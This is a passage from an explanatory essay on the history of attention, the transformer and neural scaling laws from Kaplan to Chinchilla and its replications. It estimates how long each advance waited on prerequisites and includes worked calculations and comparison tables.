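A learned weighted sum that depends on the input therefore existed more than 20 years before Bahdanau's paper, but it lacked two parts of his version. It had no softmax, so the weights did not compete for a fixed total, and its matrix M stayed the same size however long the sequence was. The recent primer *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* describes fast-weight networks as recurrent networks whose state is a matrix instead of a vector, which gives them more memory, but still a limited amount. Bahdanau's network stored one annotation per source word, so its memory grew with the sentence.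 Schmidhuber has a good claim to an early form of the mathematics, but not to a working translator. Bahdanau says that his laboratory reached the idea independently, and Turing Post found no evidence that fast weights had influenced it.

### The three times

AlexNet can serve as the previous advance in the chain because it persuaded people to try neural networks on other problems. Cho's June 2014 paper begins by citing it, and Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper. Bahdanau's paper appeared on 1 September 2014, 23 months after AlexNet was presented in October 2012. Cho places the invention in the summer of 2014, so the table below assumes that work began in June.

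| Last prerequisite to arrive | Ready date | Waiting (months) | Unused (months) | Working (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet itself | October 2012 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's encoder-decoder | October 2013 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Cho's gated recurrent encoder-decoder | June 2014 | 20 | 0 | 3 |

Cho's June paper was probably not a prerequisite for attention. Bahdanau was one of its authors and had the network before outsiders did, and LSTM units could have replaced the new gated ones. Some encoder-decoder was necessary, though, because Bahdanau was fixing a fault that could be seen only after someone had built a translator. The latest prerequisite was therefore Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's translation model of October 2013. Even so, the 12-month wait was for other people's ideas, since no new chip or dataset held up Kalchbrenner and Blunsom, as far as the record shows.

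### Was the idea waiting for GPUs?

Bahdanau believes that somebody else would soon have invented attention, and that all that had been missing was fast enough GPUs. The training times partly support this. Cho wrote in 2015 that a good translation model took three to twelve days to train on a then-current GPU, and that he could not estimate the time on ordinary processors. If the 40-fold speed-up that Cireşan's group measured in 2010 applied here, Bahdanau's 111-hour run would have taken about six months on a CPU.

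By late 2010, though, the hardware was nearly good enough. That November, Nvidia released the GTX 580, the card later used for AlexNet. Its peak speed was about 1.6 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 5.2 trillion for the Quadro K6000 that Bahdanau used. If training time is inversely proportional to peak speed, the 111-hour run would have taken about 15 days and the 252-hour run about five weeks. Memory would have been a worse problem. With 80 sentences of 50 words in a batch and 30,000 possible words at each position, the output probabilities alone fill 480 megabytes, and the GTX 580 came with as little as 1.5 gigabytes. A 2010 group would have needed smaller batches or, like AlexNet, two cards.

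Most of the other parts were also available. Bidirectional recurrent networks and LSTMs dated from 1997. Bengio's laboratory first released Theano, the library that calculated the gradients, in June 2010. Conventional systems already learned from large collections of translated text. The Montréal group did use two later training aids, an automatic step-size rule from 2012 and a 2013 paper's method of capping gradients that grow too large, but both are short calculations that a determined group could have worked out earlier.

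Attention also needed less hardware than its main competitor, Google's model, which used eight GPUs to get good translations from a fixed-length vector. Slow chips therefore explain the lack of neural translators before 2010 better than they explain the lack of attention between 2011 and 2014. A researcher in 2010 would have had to commit weeks of GPU time to replacing the whole statistical system with one network. This was two years before AlexNet, and no neural translator was yet good enough to show where the approach failed.

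## From attention to the transformer, 2014 to 2017

Bahdanau's translator could look back at any source word, but it still used recurrent networks to read and write one word at a time. In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google published the transformer, a translator that kept attention and dropped the recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the first network to turn one sequence into another using attention alone. The transformer appeared 33 months after Bahdanau's paper, and nearly all of its parts came from earlier work.

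### Why recurrent networks were slow

A recurrent network processes the words of a sentence one after another, so researchers kept the GPU busy by processing many sentences at once. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight people who wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, explains the limits of this in The Batch's *AI Transformed*. On modern chips, arithmetic takes little time compared with moving data. A chip that multiplies a single vector by a weight matrix spends 99% of the time reading the matrix from memory, so it runs efficiently only when many examples share each read. The intermediate results for all those examples then fill the memory, which limits the size of the network and the length of the text.

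Jakob Uszkoreit, another of the eight, recalls in *Using AI to Take Bio Farther with Jakob Uszkoreit* (Pande, Uszkoreit and Webb, 2023) that Google's first neural translation system never trained on all the available text, as far as he knows, because training was too slow. Google's search teams had 1,000 to 10,000 times more text than was available for translation. On that data, simple networks that averaged the words of a sentence and ignored their order did better than LSTMs, because they trained 10 to 100 times faster and so could use more of it. Such a network cannot distinguish "all the restaurants nearby except Italian" from "all Italian restaurants except nearby". Uszkoreit wanted a network that trained about as fast but took account of how words relate to each other.

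### Self-attention, step by step

Self-attention scores the words of a sentence against each other, whereas the decoder in Bahdanau's translator scored the words of a separate source sentence. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to carry information about "bank" forward word by word until it reaches "river". With self-attention, the network compares the two words directly and can settle the meaning of "bank" in one step.

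Each word starts as a vector of 512 numbers. The network multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then calculates a new vector for "bank" as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every word in the sentence, including "bank". (A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.)
2. Divide each of these scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key.
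3. Apply softmax to the scores to get the weights.
4. Add up the values of all the words, each multiplied by its weight.

If the queries, keys and values of all the words form the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the calculation for the whole sentence is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose the keys have four entries and the query for "bank" scores 0 with "arrived", 2 with "bank" and 4 with "river". Dividing by √4 gives 0, 1 and 2, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so two thirds of the new vector for "bank" comes from "river". Without the division, the weight of "river" would be 0.87. The effect grows with the length of the keys. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k. With the transformer's 64-entry keys, a typical score is around 8, and e⁸ is about 3,000. Without the division, softmax would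 often give nearly all the weight to one word, and the gradient would almost vanish.

Dot-product attention already existed, and Shazeer proposed scaling the dot products. Bahdanau had scored each pair of words with a small tanh network. A dot product is cruder, but a GPU can calculate all the scores for a sentence in one matrix multiplication, for which very fast code exists.

One set of attention weights can blur several relationships between words into a single average, so the transformer runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and produces 64 numbers per word. The network joins the eight outputs into 512 numbers and multiplies them by one more matrix. Because each head is an eighth of the full width, all eight take about as much computation as one full-width head. In the trained network, two heads linked "its" to the noun it referred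 to, and many linked "making" to "more difficult" several words later.

After attention, each word's vector passes through a small feedforward network with 2,048 ReLU units, the same for every position. The encoder and decoder each have six such layers. Each decoder layer also attends to the encoder's output, much as Bahdanau's decoder did. To stop the decoder from using words it has yet to write, the program sets their attention scores to −∞, which makes their weights zero. Because the correct translation is available in training, the GPU can process all its words at once. When translating new text, the decoder still writes one word at a time.

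Self-attention on its own ignores word order, so the transformer adds a position-specific pattern of sine and cosine values to each vector.

### Sequential operations

Vaswani and colleagues compare layer types by how their computational requirements grow. Here n is the number of words, d is the length of each vector, k is the width of a convolutional filter and r is the number of neighbours a word may attend to. O notation ignores constant factors.

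| Layer type | Calculation per layer | Sequential operations | Steps between the most distant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(n² · d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n · d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k · n · d²) | O(1) | O(log_k n) |
| Self-attention, r neighbours only | O(r · n · d) | O(1) | O(n/r) |

Self-attention also needs less arithmetic than a recurrent layer for short texts. For a 30-word sentence and vectors of 512 numbers, n² · d is about 460,000 and n · d² is about 7.9 million. The two are equal at about 512 words, and self-attention needs more arithmetic for longer texts. The transformer still has to run its layers in order, but it has six layers regardless of sentence length.

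Convolutional translation models such as DeepMind's ByteNet (October 2016) and Facebook's ConvS2S (May 2017) could already be trained in parallel. But their filters cover only nearby words, so distant words can influence each other only through several layers. The number of operations needed to relate two words grows with the distance between them, linearly in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet, while the transformer needs only one.

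### Training costs and translation scores

The team trained a base model with 65 million weights for 12 hours and a big model with 213 million weights for 3.5 days, each on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The other systems in the table below include GNMT, Google's LSTM translator from 2016, and MoE, a system Shazeer published in January 2017. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks.

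| System | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| MoE | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
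| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

In translation into German, the base model beat every earlier system with about a third of the compute of ConvS2S, the single network in the table that had used the least. The big model used as much compute as GNMT and scored 3.8 BLEU points more. In French, the base model scored below all its rivals, and the big one used about a fifth as much compute as the rival that used the least. The big model's French score is uncertain because Vaswani and colleagues give it as 41.8 in their abstract and table but 41.0 in the text. At 41.0, the big model would still beat every single network but lose to the GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles.

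The FLOP figures are estimates of how much computation the hardware could have done during training. For each system, Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for that model of GPU. For the base model, 12 hours × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion FLOP per second comes to 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

The transformer also worked outside translation. With little adjustment, a four-layer version learned to mark the grammatical structure of English sentences from about 40,000 examples, scoring 91.3 out of 100. A recurrent network trained on the same text scored 88.3, and two versions of a specialised parser from 2016 scored 91.7 and 93.3.

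### The parts and their dates

Four parts of the transformer came from researchers who were working on other problems. In December 2014 Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for every weight. In August 2015 Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch applied byte-pair encoding to translation. It splits rare words into common pieces, so a network can translate words outside its vocabulary, which the Montréal networks could not do. In December 2015 Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft used residual connections for image recognition. Each layer adds its result to its input, x + f(x), which gives the error signal a direct path back through a deep network. Layer normalisation, which Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published in July 2016, rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard mean and spread.

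Attention within one sentence also predates the transformer. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata added it to an LSTM in January 2016. That June, Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström, Dipanjan Das and Uszkoreit published a network that used attention without recurrence.

Vaswani and colleagues retrained their base model with various settings changed, but they never removed Adam, byte-pair encoding, residual connections or layer normalisation, so the evidence on these comes from later work. In 2023 Bobby He and colleagues trained deep transformers without normalisation as fast as standard ones. When they also removed the residual connections, training took about five times as many steps. In 2021 a Google team showed that a transformer could read raw bytes instead of word pieces. These results only partly show what a competent group could have done in 2016, without later techniques. ConvS2S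 is better evidence on layer normalisation, because it used a different kind of normalisation, published in February 2016.

| Part | Date | Indispensable? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | Yes |
| Adam | December 2014 | Unclear, but early enough not to affect the ready date |
| Byte-pair encoding | August 2015 | No, though it helped with rare words |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Yes, in practice |
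| Attention within one sentence | January 2016 | Yes, but it is the same calculation with different inputs |
| P100 GPU | 2016 | No |
| Layer normalisation | July 2016 | Probably not |
| ByteNet | October 2016 | No, it was a rival design |
| ConvS2S | May 2017 | No, it was a rival design |

The judgement on the P100 comes from comparing its speed with that of the older K40, which Nvidia had sold since late 2013. Vaswani and colleagues rate the P100 at 9.5 trillion FLOP per second and the K40 at 3.7 trillion. On eight K40s, the base model would have taken about 31 hours to train and the big model nine days. Sutskever's team spent slightly longer, ten days, training its translator on eight GPUs in 2014. The K40 had 12 gigabytes of memory to the P100's 16, so Vaswani's team might have needed smaller batches.

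Faster chips sped up the research. The team's published comparison has 19 versions of the model, including the base model, each trained for 100,000 steps. If each took 12 hours on a machine with P100s, training them all in turn would have taken nine and a half days, and more than three weeks on a machine with K40s. According to the paper's note on contributions, Niki Parmar tried "countless model variants", so the published versions were a small part of the work.

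### The project

Accounts differ on when the idea began. Steven Levy, in his 2024 *Wired* history of the project, dates Uszkoreit's interest in self-attention to around 2014. Uszkoreit says he and his colleagues recognised the trouble with recurrent networks two years before the paper, which would be 2015.

The June 2016 paper by Parikh and his co-authors was an early test. Their network judged whether one sentence followed from another by comparing their words. Uszkoreit wanted to take the idea further, but according to Levy his co-authors moved on to using what they already had. Google Research's *Jakob Uszkoreit* page is consistent with this. It lists a 2017 paper by Täckström, Das, Uszkoreit and two others on recognising paraphrased questions, a practical problem for a search company.

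The transformer project started in 2016. NBC Chicago reported that Illia Polosukhin, a manager in Uszkoreit's part of Google, went back to his desk after a brainstorming lunch to build what may have been the first transformer. According to *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (Dawson, 2023), Ashish Vaswani joined Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, and began work on the transformer that same year. Uszkoreit, Polosukhin and Vaswani wrote a design document, and Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models.

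Polosukhin was about to leave to start a company. In *The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem, Uszkoreit says that this helped. Polosukhin had handed over his team, could use Google's computers for a few more months and had nothing to lose. His attitude drew in others. It still took "many months" for the model to look like more than a curiosity.

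By Levy's account, the early model then matched LSTMs but stopped improving. In 2017 Shazeer overheard colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention, and joined them. He wrote his own version of the code, and the results improved quickly. The team submitted its paper for the 19 May deadline of the year's main machine-learning conference and made it public on 12 June.

### Level with the LSTMs

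When the model stalled, the team already had the main idea, to replace recurrence with attention, and Google had plenty of GPUs. The team then made a set of smaller design choices and improved the code. Its tests show how much such choices could matter. On a German development set, the base model scored 25.8. It scored 24.9 with one attention head instead of eight, 24.6 without dropout, and 25.3 without label smoothing (training the network to be slightly less certain of the right answer). These three drops add up to 2.6 points, close to the base model's 2.7-point lead over GNMT on the separate test set.

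The match is partly luck, since the losses come from different data and don't necessarily add up. There is also no public record of which details the early model lacked, except that Shazeer contributed multi-head attention and the scaled dot product. Still, a transformer without a few such details would plausibly have tied with a good LSTM, as the early one did.

Some of the details are small ideas, and others are closer to craft. The step size for training, for example, follows the formula

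step size = d^(−0.5) · min(s^(−0.5), s · 4000^(−1.5))

where s is the number of training steps so far and d is 512. It rises in a straight line to about 0.0007 at step 4,000 and then falls. No theory in the paper leads to 4,000. *Attention Is All You Need* also credits Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez with Tensor2Tensor, a software library that replaced the earlier code, "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". Levy gives more of the credit to Shazeer's rewrite. Both accounts put the breakthrough after the team had replaced its code.

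The team kept improving the model after the design had settled. Uszkoreit says that by the time the paper formally came out, they could reach the same quality with one GPU that had earlier taken eight. He also doubts that anyone is a leading expert in all the skills the project needed, from attention to optimisers to fast code. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would derive the design one step at a time. It uses an invented history because, by its account, the real discovery took "a huge amount of trial-and-error".

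Someone outside Google could have had the same idea in 2016, built an ordinary version, found that it only matched an LSTM, and reasonably given up. They probably would not have published the attempt. The quality of the implementation therefore determined whether the idea looked worth pursuing, as well as how well it finally worked. Faster researchers would have spent less time on coding and guesswork, but each trial of a base model would still have taken 12 hours.

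### The three times

September 2014 to June 2017 is 33 months. Dawson gives only 2016 for the start of the work, so the table uses June 2016, which could be off by up to six months in either direction. The strict list includes only the parts that a group at the time could not have done without. The loose list includes every inherited part of the finished model and the GPU it trained on.

| Prerequisites | Ready date | Waiting (months) | Unused (months) | Working (months) |
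|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | September 2014 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Strict list (last to arrive: residual connections) | December 2015 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Loose list (last to arrive: layer normalisation) | July 2016 | 22 | 0 | 11 |
| Loose list plus ByteNet | October 2016 | 25 | 0 | 8 |

ByteNet, in the last row, counts as a dependency only if the transformer team needed someone else to show first that a translation model without recurrence could compete with recurrent ones. It is the least convincing entry, because Uszkoreit had decided to look for such a model before ByteNet came out. Counting ConvS2S as a dependency would move the ready date to May 2017, a month before the transformer paper was published, when the model was nearly finished.

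On the strict list, 18 of the 33 months came after the ready date, a much larger share than AlexNet's 40 of 274. The other 15 months were spent waiting for residual connections, which need only an extra addition per layer and no new kind of chip. The transformer was idea-limited on both lists, although its advantage over LSTMs grows with compute and so would have been smaller on older hardware.

The start date is also debatable. If the project began with Uszkoreit's insight in 2015, again taken as June because the month is unknown, then under the strict list there was no unused time and 18 months of working time. For the first six of those months, Uszkoreit had a direction but no team working on a full translator.

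## Scaling laws, from early learning curves to the Chinchilla correction

The transformer paper gives results for models of 65 million and 213 million weights. The larger one translated better, but two sizes are too few to predict how a model a hundred times larger would do. Scaling laws are formulas for such predictions. Researchers train many networks of different sizes, or on different amounts of data, and fit a curve to the losses. In most cases the loss falls as a power of the quantity they varied:

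L = (k/x)^α

A simple scaling law has the form L = kx^(−α), where L is the loss, x is the network's size, the amount of training data or the compute, and k and α are fitted constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the loss by 2^(−α), so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If α is 0.5, four times as much data halves the loss. If α is 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much data.

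A company that can afford a very large training run only once wants to forecast its final loss before starting. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes fitting the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss and C is the training compute, to runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. The constant c is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty.

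### Learning curves from 1993 to 2019

In 1993 Corinna Cortes and her colleagues at Bell Labs wanted to avoid training poor classifiers on a whole dataset. They trained each candidate on small subsets of increasing size and fitted the error on test examples as

E = a + b/n^α

where n is the number of training examples and a is the error the classifier would reach with unlimited data. The fit let them estimate a from the small runs and give the expensive full run only to promising candidates. They demonstrated the method on single-layer and multi-layer networks.

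Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft published a similar experiment on text in 2001. The task was to choose the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". They increased the training text up to a billion words, and the error was still falling at that size.

The Chinese search company Baidu published the first broad study of neural network scaling in December 2017. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) split large datasets into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They then searched for the best model size for each subset. Error followed a power law in dataset size in every field they tried.

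| Task | Exponent α | Error or loss with ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% lower |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% lower |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% lower |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% lower |
| Classifying photographs | 0.309 | 51% lower |

Theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but real networks learned much more slowly from extra data. Changing the network's design moved the learning curve up or down but left its slope the same. Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time. Their longest runs took six weeks, and their largest models often ran out of GPU memory.

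They let the model's size follow the data, so their results give no direct way to predict the loss for an arbitrary combination of the two. In September 2019 Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied both independently. On their largest text dataset, they used between 3 million and 100 million words, and models with between about 10,000 and 41 million parameters (the usual name for weights in this literature). Their basic formula for the error was

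E = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

with n for the amount of data and m for the number of parameters. They fitted a slightly extended version to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and used it to predict the larger runs. The average gap between prediction and result was 0.5% on text and 4.5% on photographs.

Training compute is roughly proportional to m times n. In the published paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues also asked which combination of m and n reaches a given error with the least compute. They wrote down the equation for the answer but did not test it on large models. The question became central to later work.

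### Kaplan's power laws

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, applied this approach to transformers at OpenAI. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only one quantity limited the result, they found

- L ∝ N^(−0.076) for the number of parameters N
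- L ∝ D^(−0.095) for the number of training tokens D
- L ∝ C^(−0.050) for the compute C, if the researchers choose the best model size for each budget

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute lowers it by a little over 3%. The network's shape mattered much less. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

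Compute, model size and data are linked by a simple relation:

C = 6ND

For each token, a model with N parameters multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2N operations. Backpropagation takes about 4N more, so training takes about 6N operations per token. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the number of parameters therefore halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on.

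Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, writing that "big models may be more important than big data". The best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.73, and the best dataset size D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

Over the next two years, large language models trained on relatively little text for their size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Google's LaMDA, AI21's Jurassic, DeepMind's Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia all trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

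### The Chinchilla experiments

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

1. They trained each model size for several different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded which run had the lowest loss, and fitted power laws to the winners.
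2. They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget they trained models of various sizes, adjusting the amount of text so that the total compute stayed the same. The loss was high for very small and very large models and lowest in between, so each budget had a visible best size.
3. They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs and calculated the best split from it.

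The formula has the same form as Rosenfeld's:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a finite amount of training. (The loss uses natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.44 bits.) To find the best split, one minimises L while holding 6ND constant. At the minimum,

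α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At the best split of compute, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. If one would lower it more, shifting compute towards it would help. So the best model size N grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)), and if α and β are similar, model size and data should grow at the same rate.

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
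| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Formula for the loss | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With ten times the compute, the DeepMind result calls for a model about three times larger and about three times more text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their scaling law against Kaplan's. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's law predicted an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs predicted 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

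Chinchilla's budget was about 200 times the largest in the fixed-budget experiments, so the prediction held far outside the range of those experiments. But DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the method that adjusts the weights, and kept a more precise copy of the weights during training. These changes alone lowered the loss in a test on a model with 680 million parameters, so part of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher may be due to them rather than to the amount of text.

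### One budget, split several ways

GPT-3 used about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The table below shows three ways to use that much compute, with the loss calculated from the formula above. The rebalanced model uses Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The last row is Chinchilla, which used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
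|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 budget, Kaplan's law | 312 billion | 168 billion | 0.050 | 0.295 | 2.04 |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3 budget, rebalanced | 51 billion | 1.03 trillion | 0.093 | 0.178 | 1.96 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Four fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from too little training text. Cutting the model to less than a third of its size and training it on more text adds 0.032 to the loss from limited model size but removes 0.073 from the loss from limited data. GPT-3 was less extreme than Kaplan's law recommended, which suggests that OpenAI did not follow the law exactly.

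The predicted gain looks small because the formula's floor, E, makes up most of the loss. The gain is easier to judge in compute. By this formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would match GPT-3's loss with about 40% of the compute.

### Why Kaplan's exponents were different

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan's error mainly to the learning rate, or step size, which developers usually lower gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group set the schedule for a full-length run and used the loss partway through to estimate how a shorter run would have done. A real short run would have lowered its learning rate before it ended and finished with a lower loss, so Kaplan's method made short runs look worse than they were. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, attributing the error to unfinished training runs.

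Drawing on later experiments, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) instead attributed most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. Their counts left out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every token in a language model's vocabulary. This omission barely changes the count for a large model but greatly understates the size of a small one.

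Kaplan's group left the embedding tables out of its parameter counts. One of its small models had 2 layers and vectors of 128 numbers, which makes about 0.4 million parameters by the group's count. The embedding tables, with 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, add another 6.6 million. One of its largest models had 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, which makes 1,475 million parameters plus 82 million in the tables. From the small model to the large one, the group's count grows by a factor of 3,750, but the total grows by a factor of only 224. Using the group's count therefore makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it really does. Pearce and Song found that repeating the Chinchilla analysis with Kaplan's way of counting and at Kaplan's small scale gives exponents close to Kaplan's.

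In the same month, June 2024, Tomer Porian and his colleagues reproduced Kaplan's law with new training runs and then removed the differences from Chinchilla one by one. They identified three causes:

- Kaplan's compute estimates ignored the last layer, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. In small models this is a large part of the work.
- Training began with a fixed warm-up of 3,000 steps, during which the learning rate rises from zero. In a run of 250,000 steps that is about 1%, but for a loss that the researchers read off at step 10,000 it is 30%.
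- The optimiser's settings were not well suited to every model size.

After correcting all three faults, Porian's group got exponents very close to Chinchilla's. They also found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential, which contradicts DeepMind's explanation. The faults distort results from small models and short runs most, so they change the slope of the fitted line. DeepMind's runs were less affected because most of its models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

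### The replication and later revisions

DeepMind's formula was also flawed, because it disagreed with DeepMind's other methods. For a 67-billion-parameter model, the formula gave an optimal training set of 4.1 trillion tokens, while DeepMind's main method gave 1.5 trillion. The uncertainty ranges for the exponent of model size did not overlap either. The formula's range was 0.454 to 0.455, and the fixed-budget method's was 0.462 to 0.534.

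In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from the plots in the Chinchilla paper and refitted its loss formula. They calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as DeepMind's would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Their new values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

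With these values the three methods agree. For Chinchilla's budget, the corrected formula gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind chose. The original fit gave about 40 billion parameters. The replication confirmed the main conclusion and corrected only the constants.

The new constants make the gain from rebalancing smaller. In the example above, rebalancing GPT-3's budget lowers the predicted loss by 0.016 instead of 0.041, and matching GPT-3 takes about 60% of its compute instead of 40%. The compute saving grows with the budget, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that it is 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels.

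Hestness's group had found that a network's design does not affect the slope of its learning curve. Gundlach and colleagues revised this result in 2025, finding that loss fell faster with compute for transformers than for LSTMs. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because Hestness's group varied data rather than compute, and its text experiments compared only recurrent designs.

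The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the formula's original constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that DeepMind's parameter counts are ambiguous by up to about 15%, but that this hardly changes the recommended ratio. Many developers now ignore the ratio because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, it minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may train a smaller one on far more text, because the smaller model costs less to run.

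Researchers have also begun to fit curves to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program rewards the good ones. In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and their colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, based on more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. A power law did not suit their data, so they used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

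R is the model's score, R₀ is its score at the start, and R_max is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway between R₀ and R_max, and s sets the steepness of the curve. The fit predicted the score of a run that took 100,000 GPU hours. Some training methods had a lower ceiling than others, so extra compute could not make up for a poor choice of method.

### From the 2017 power laws to 2020

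Hestness's paper came out 25 months before Kaplan's. No source gives a start date for Kaplan's project, so the table combines the time before work began with the time spent working. The table also covers the gap between Kaplan's paper and DeepMind's.

| Gap | Last prerequisite to arrive | Ready date | Waiting (months) | Unused and working (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Hestness's power laws | December 2017 | 0 | 25 |
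| 2017 to 2020 | Transformer without an encoder | January 2018 | 1 | 24 |
| 2017 to 2020 | Method for correcting compute for batch size | December 2018 | 12 | 13 |
| 2017 to 2020 | GPT-2, as a reason to study large models | February 2019 | 14 | 11 |
| 2020 to 2022 | Kaplan's law | January 2020 | 0 | 26 |
| 2020 to 2022 | Training text on GPT-3's scale | May 2020 | 4 | 22 |

The batch-size method estimates how many examples a program can process per weight update before extra ones become wasteful. It refined Kaplan's compute figures, but the power law was visible without it, with an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.050. Kaplan, McCandlish and others at the same laboratory developed the method, so counting it as a prerequisite would treat the team's own work as time spent waiting.

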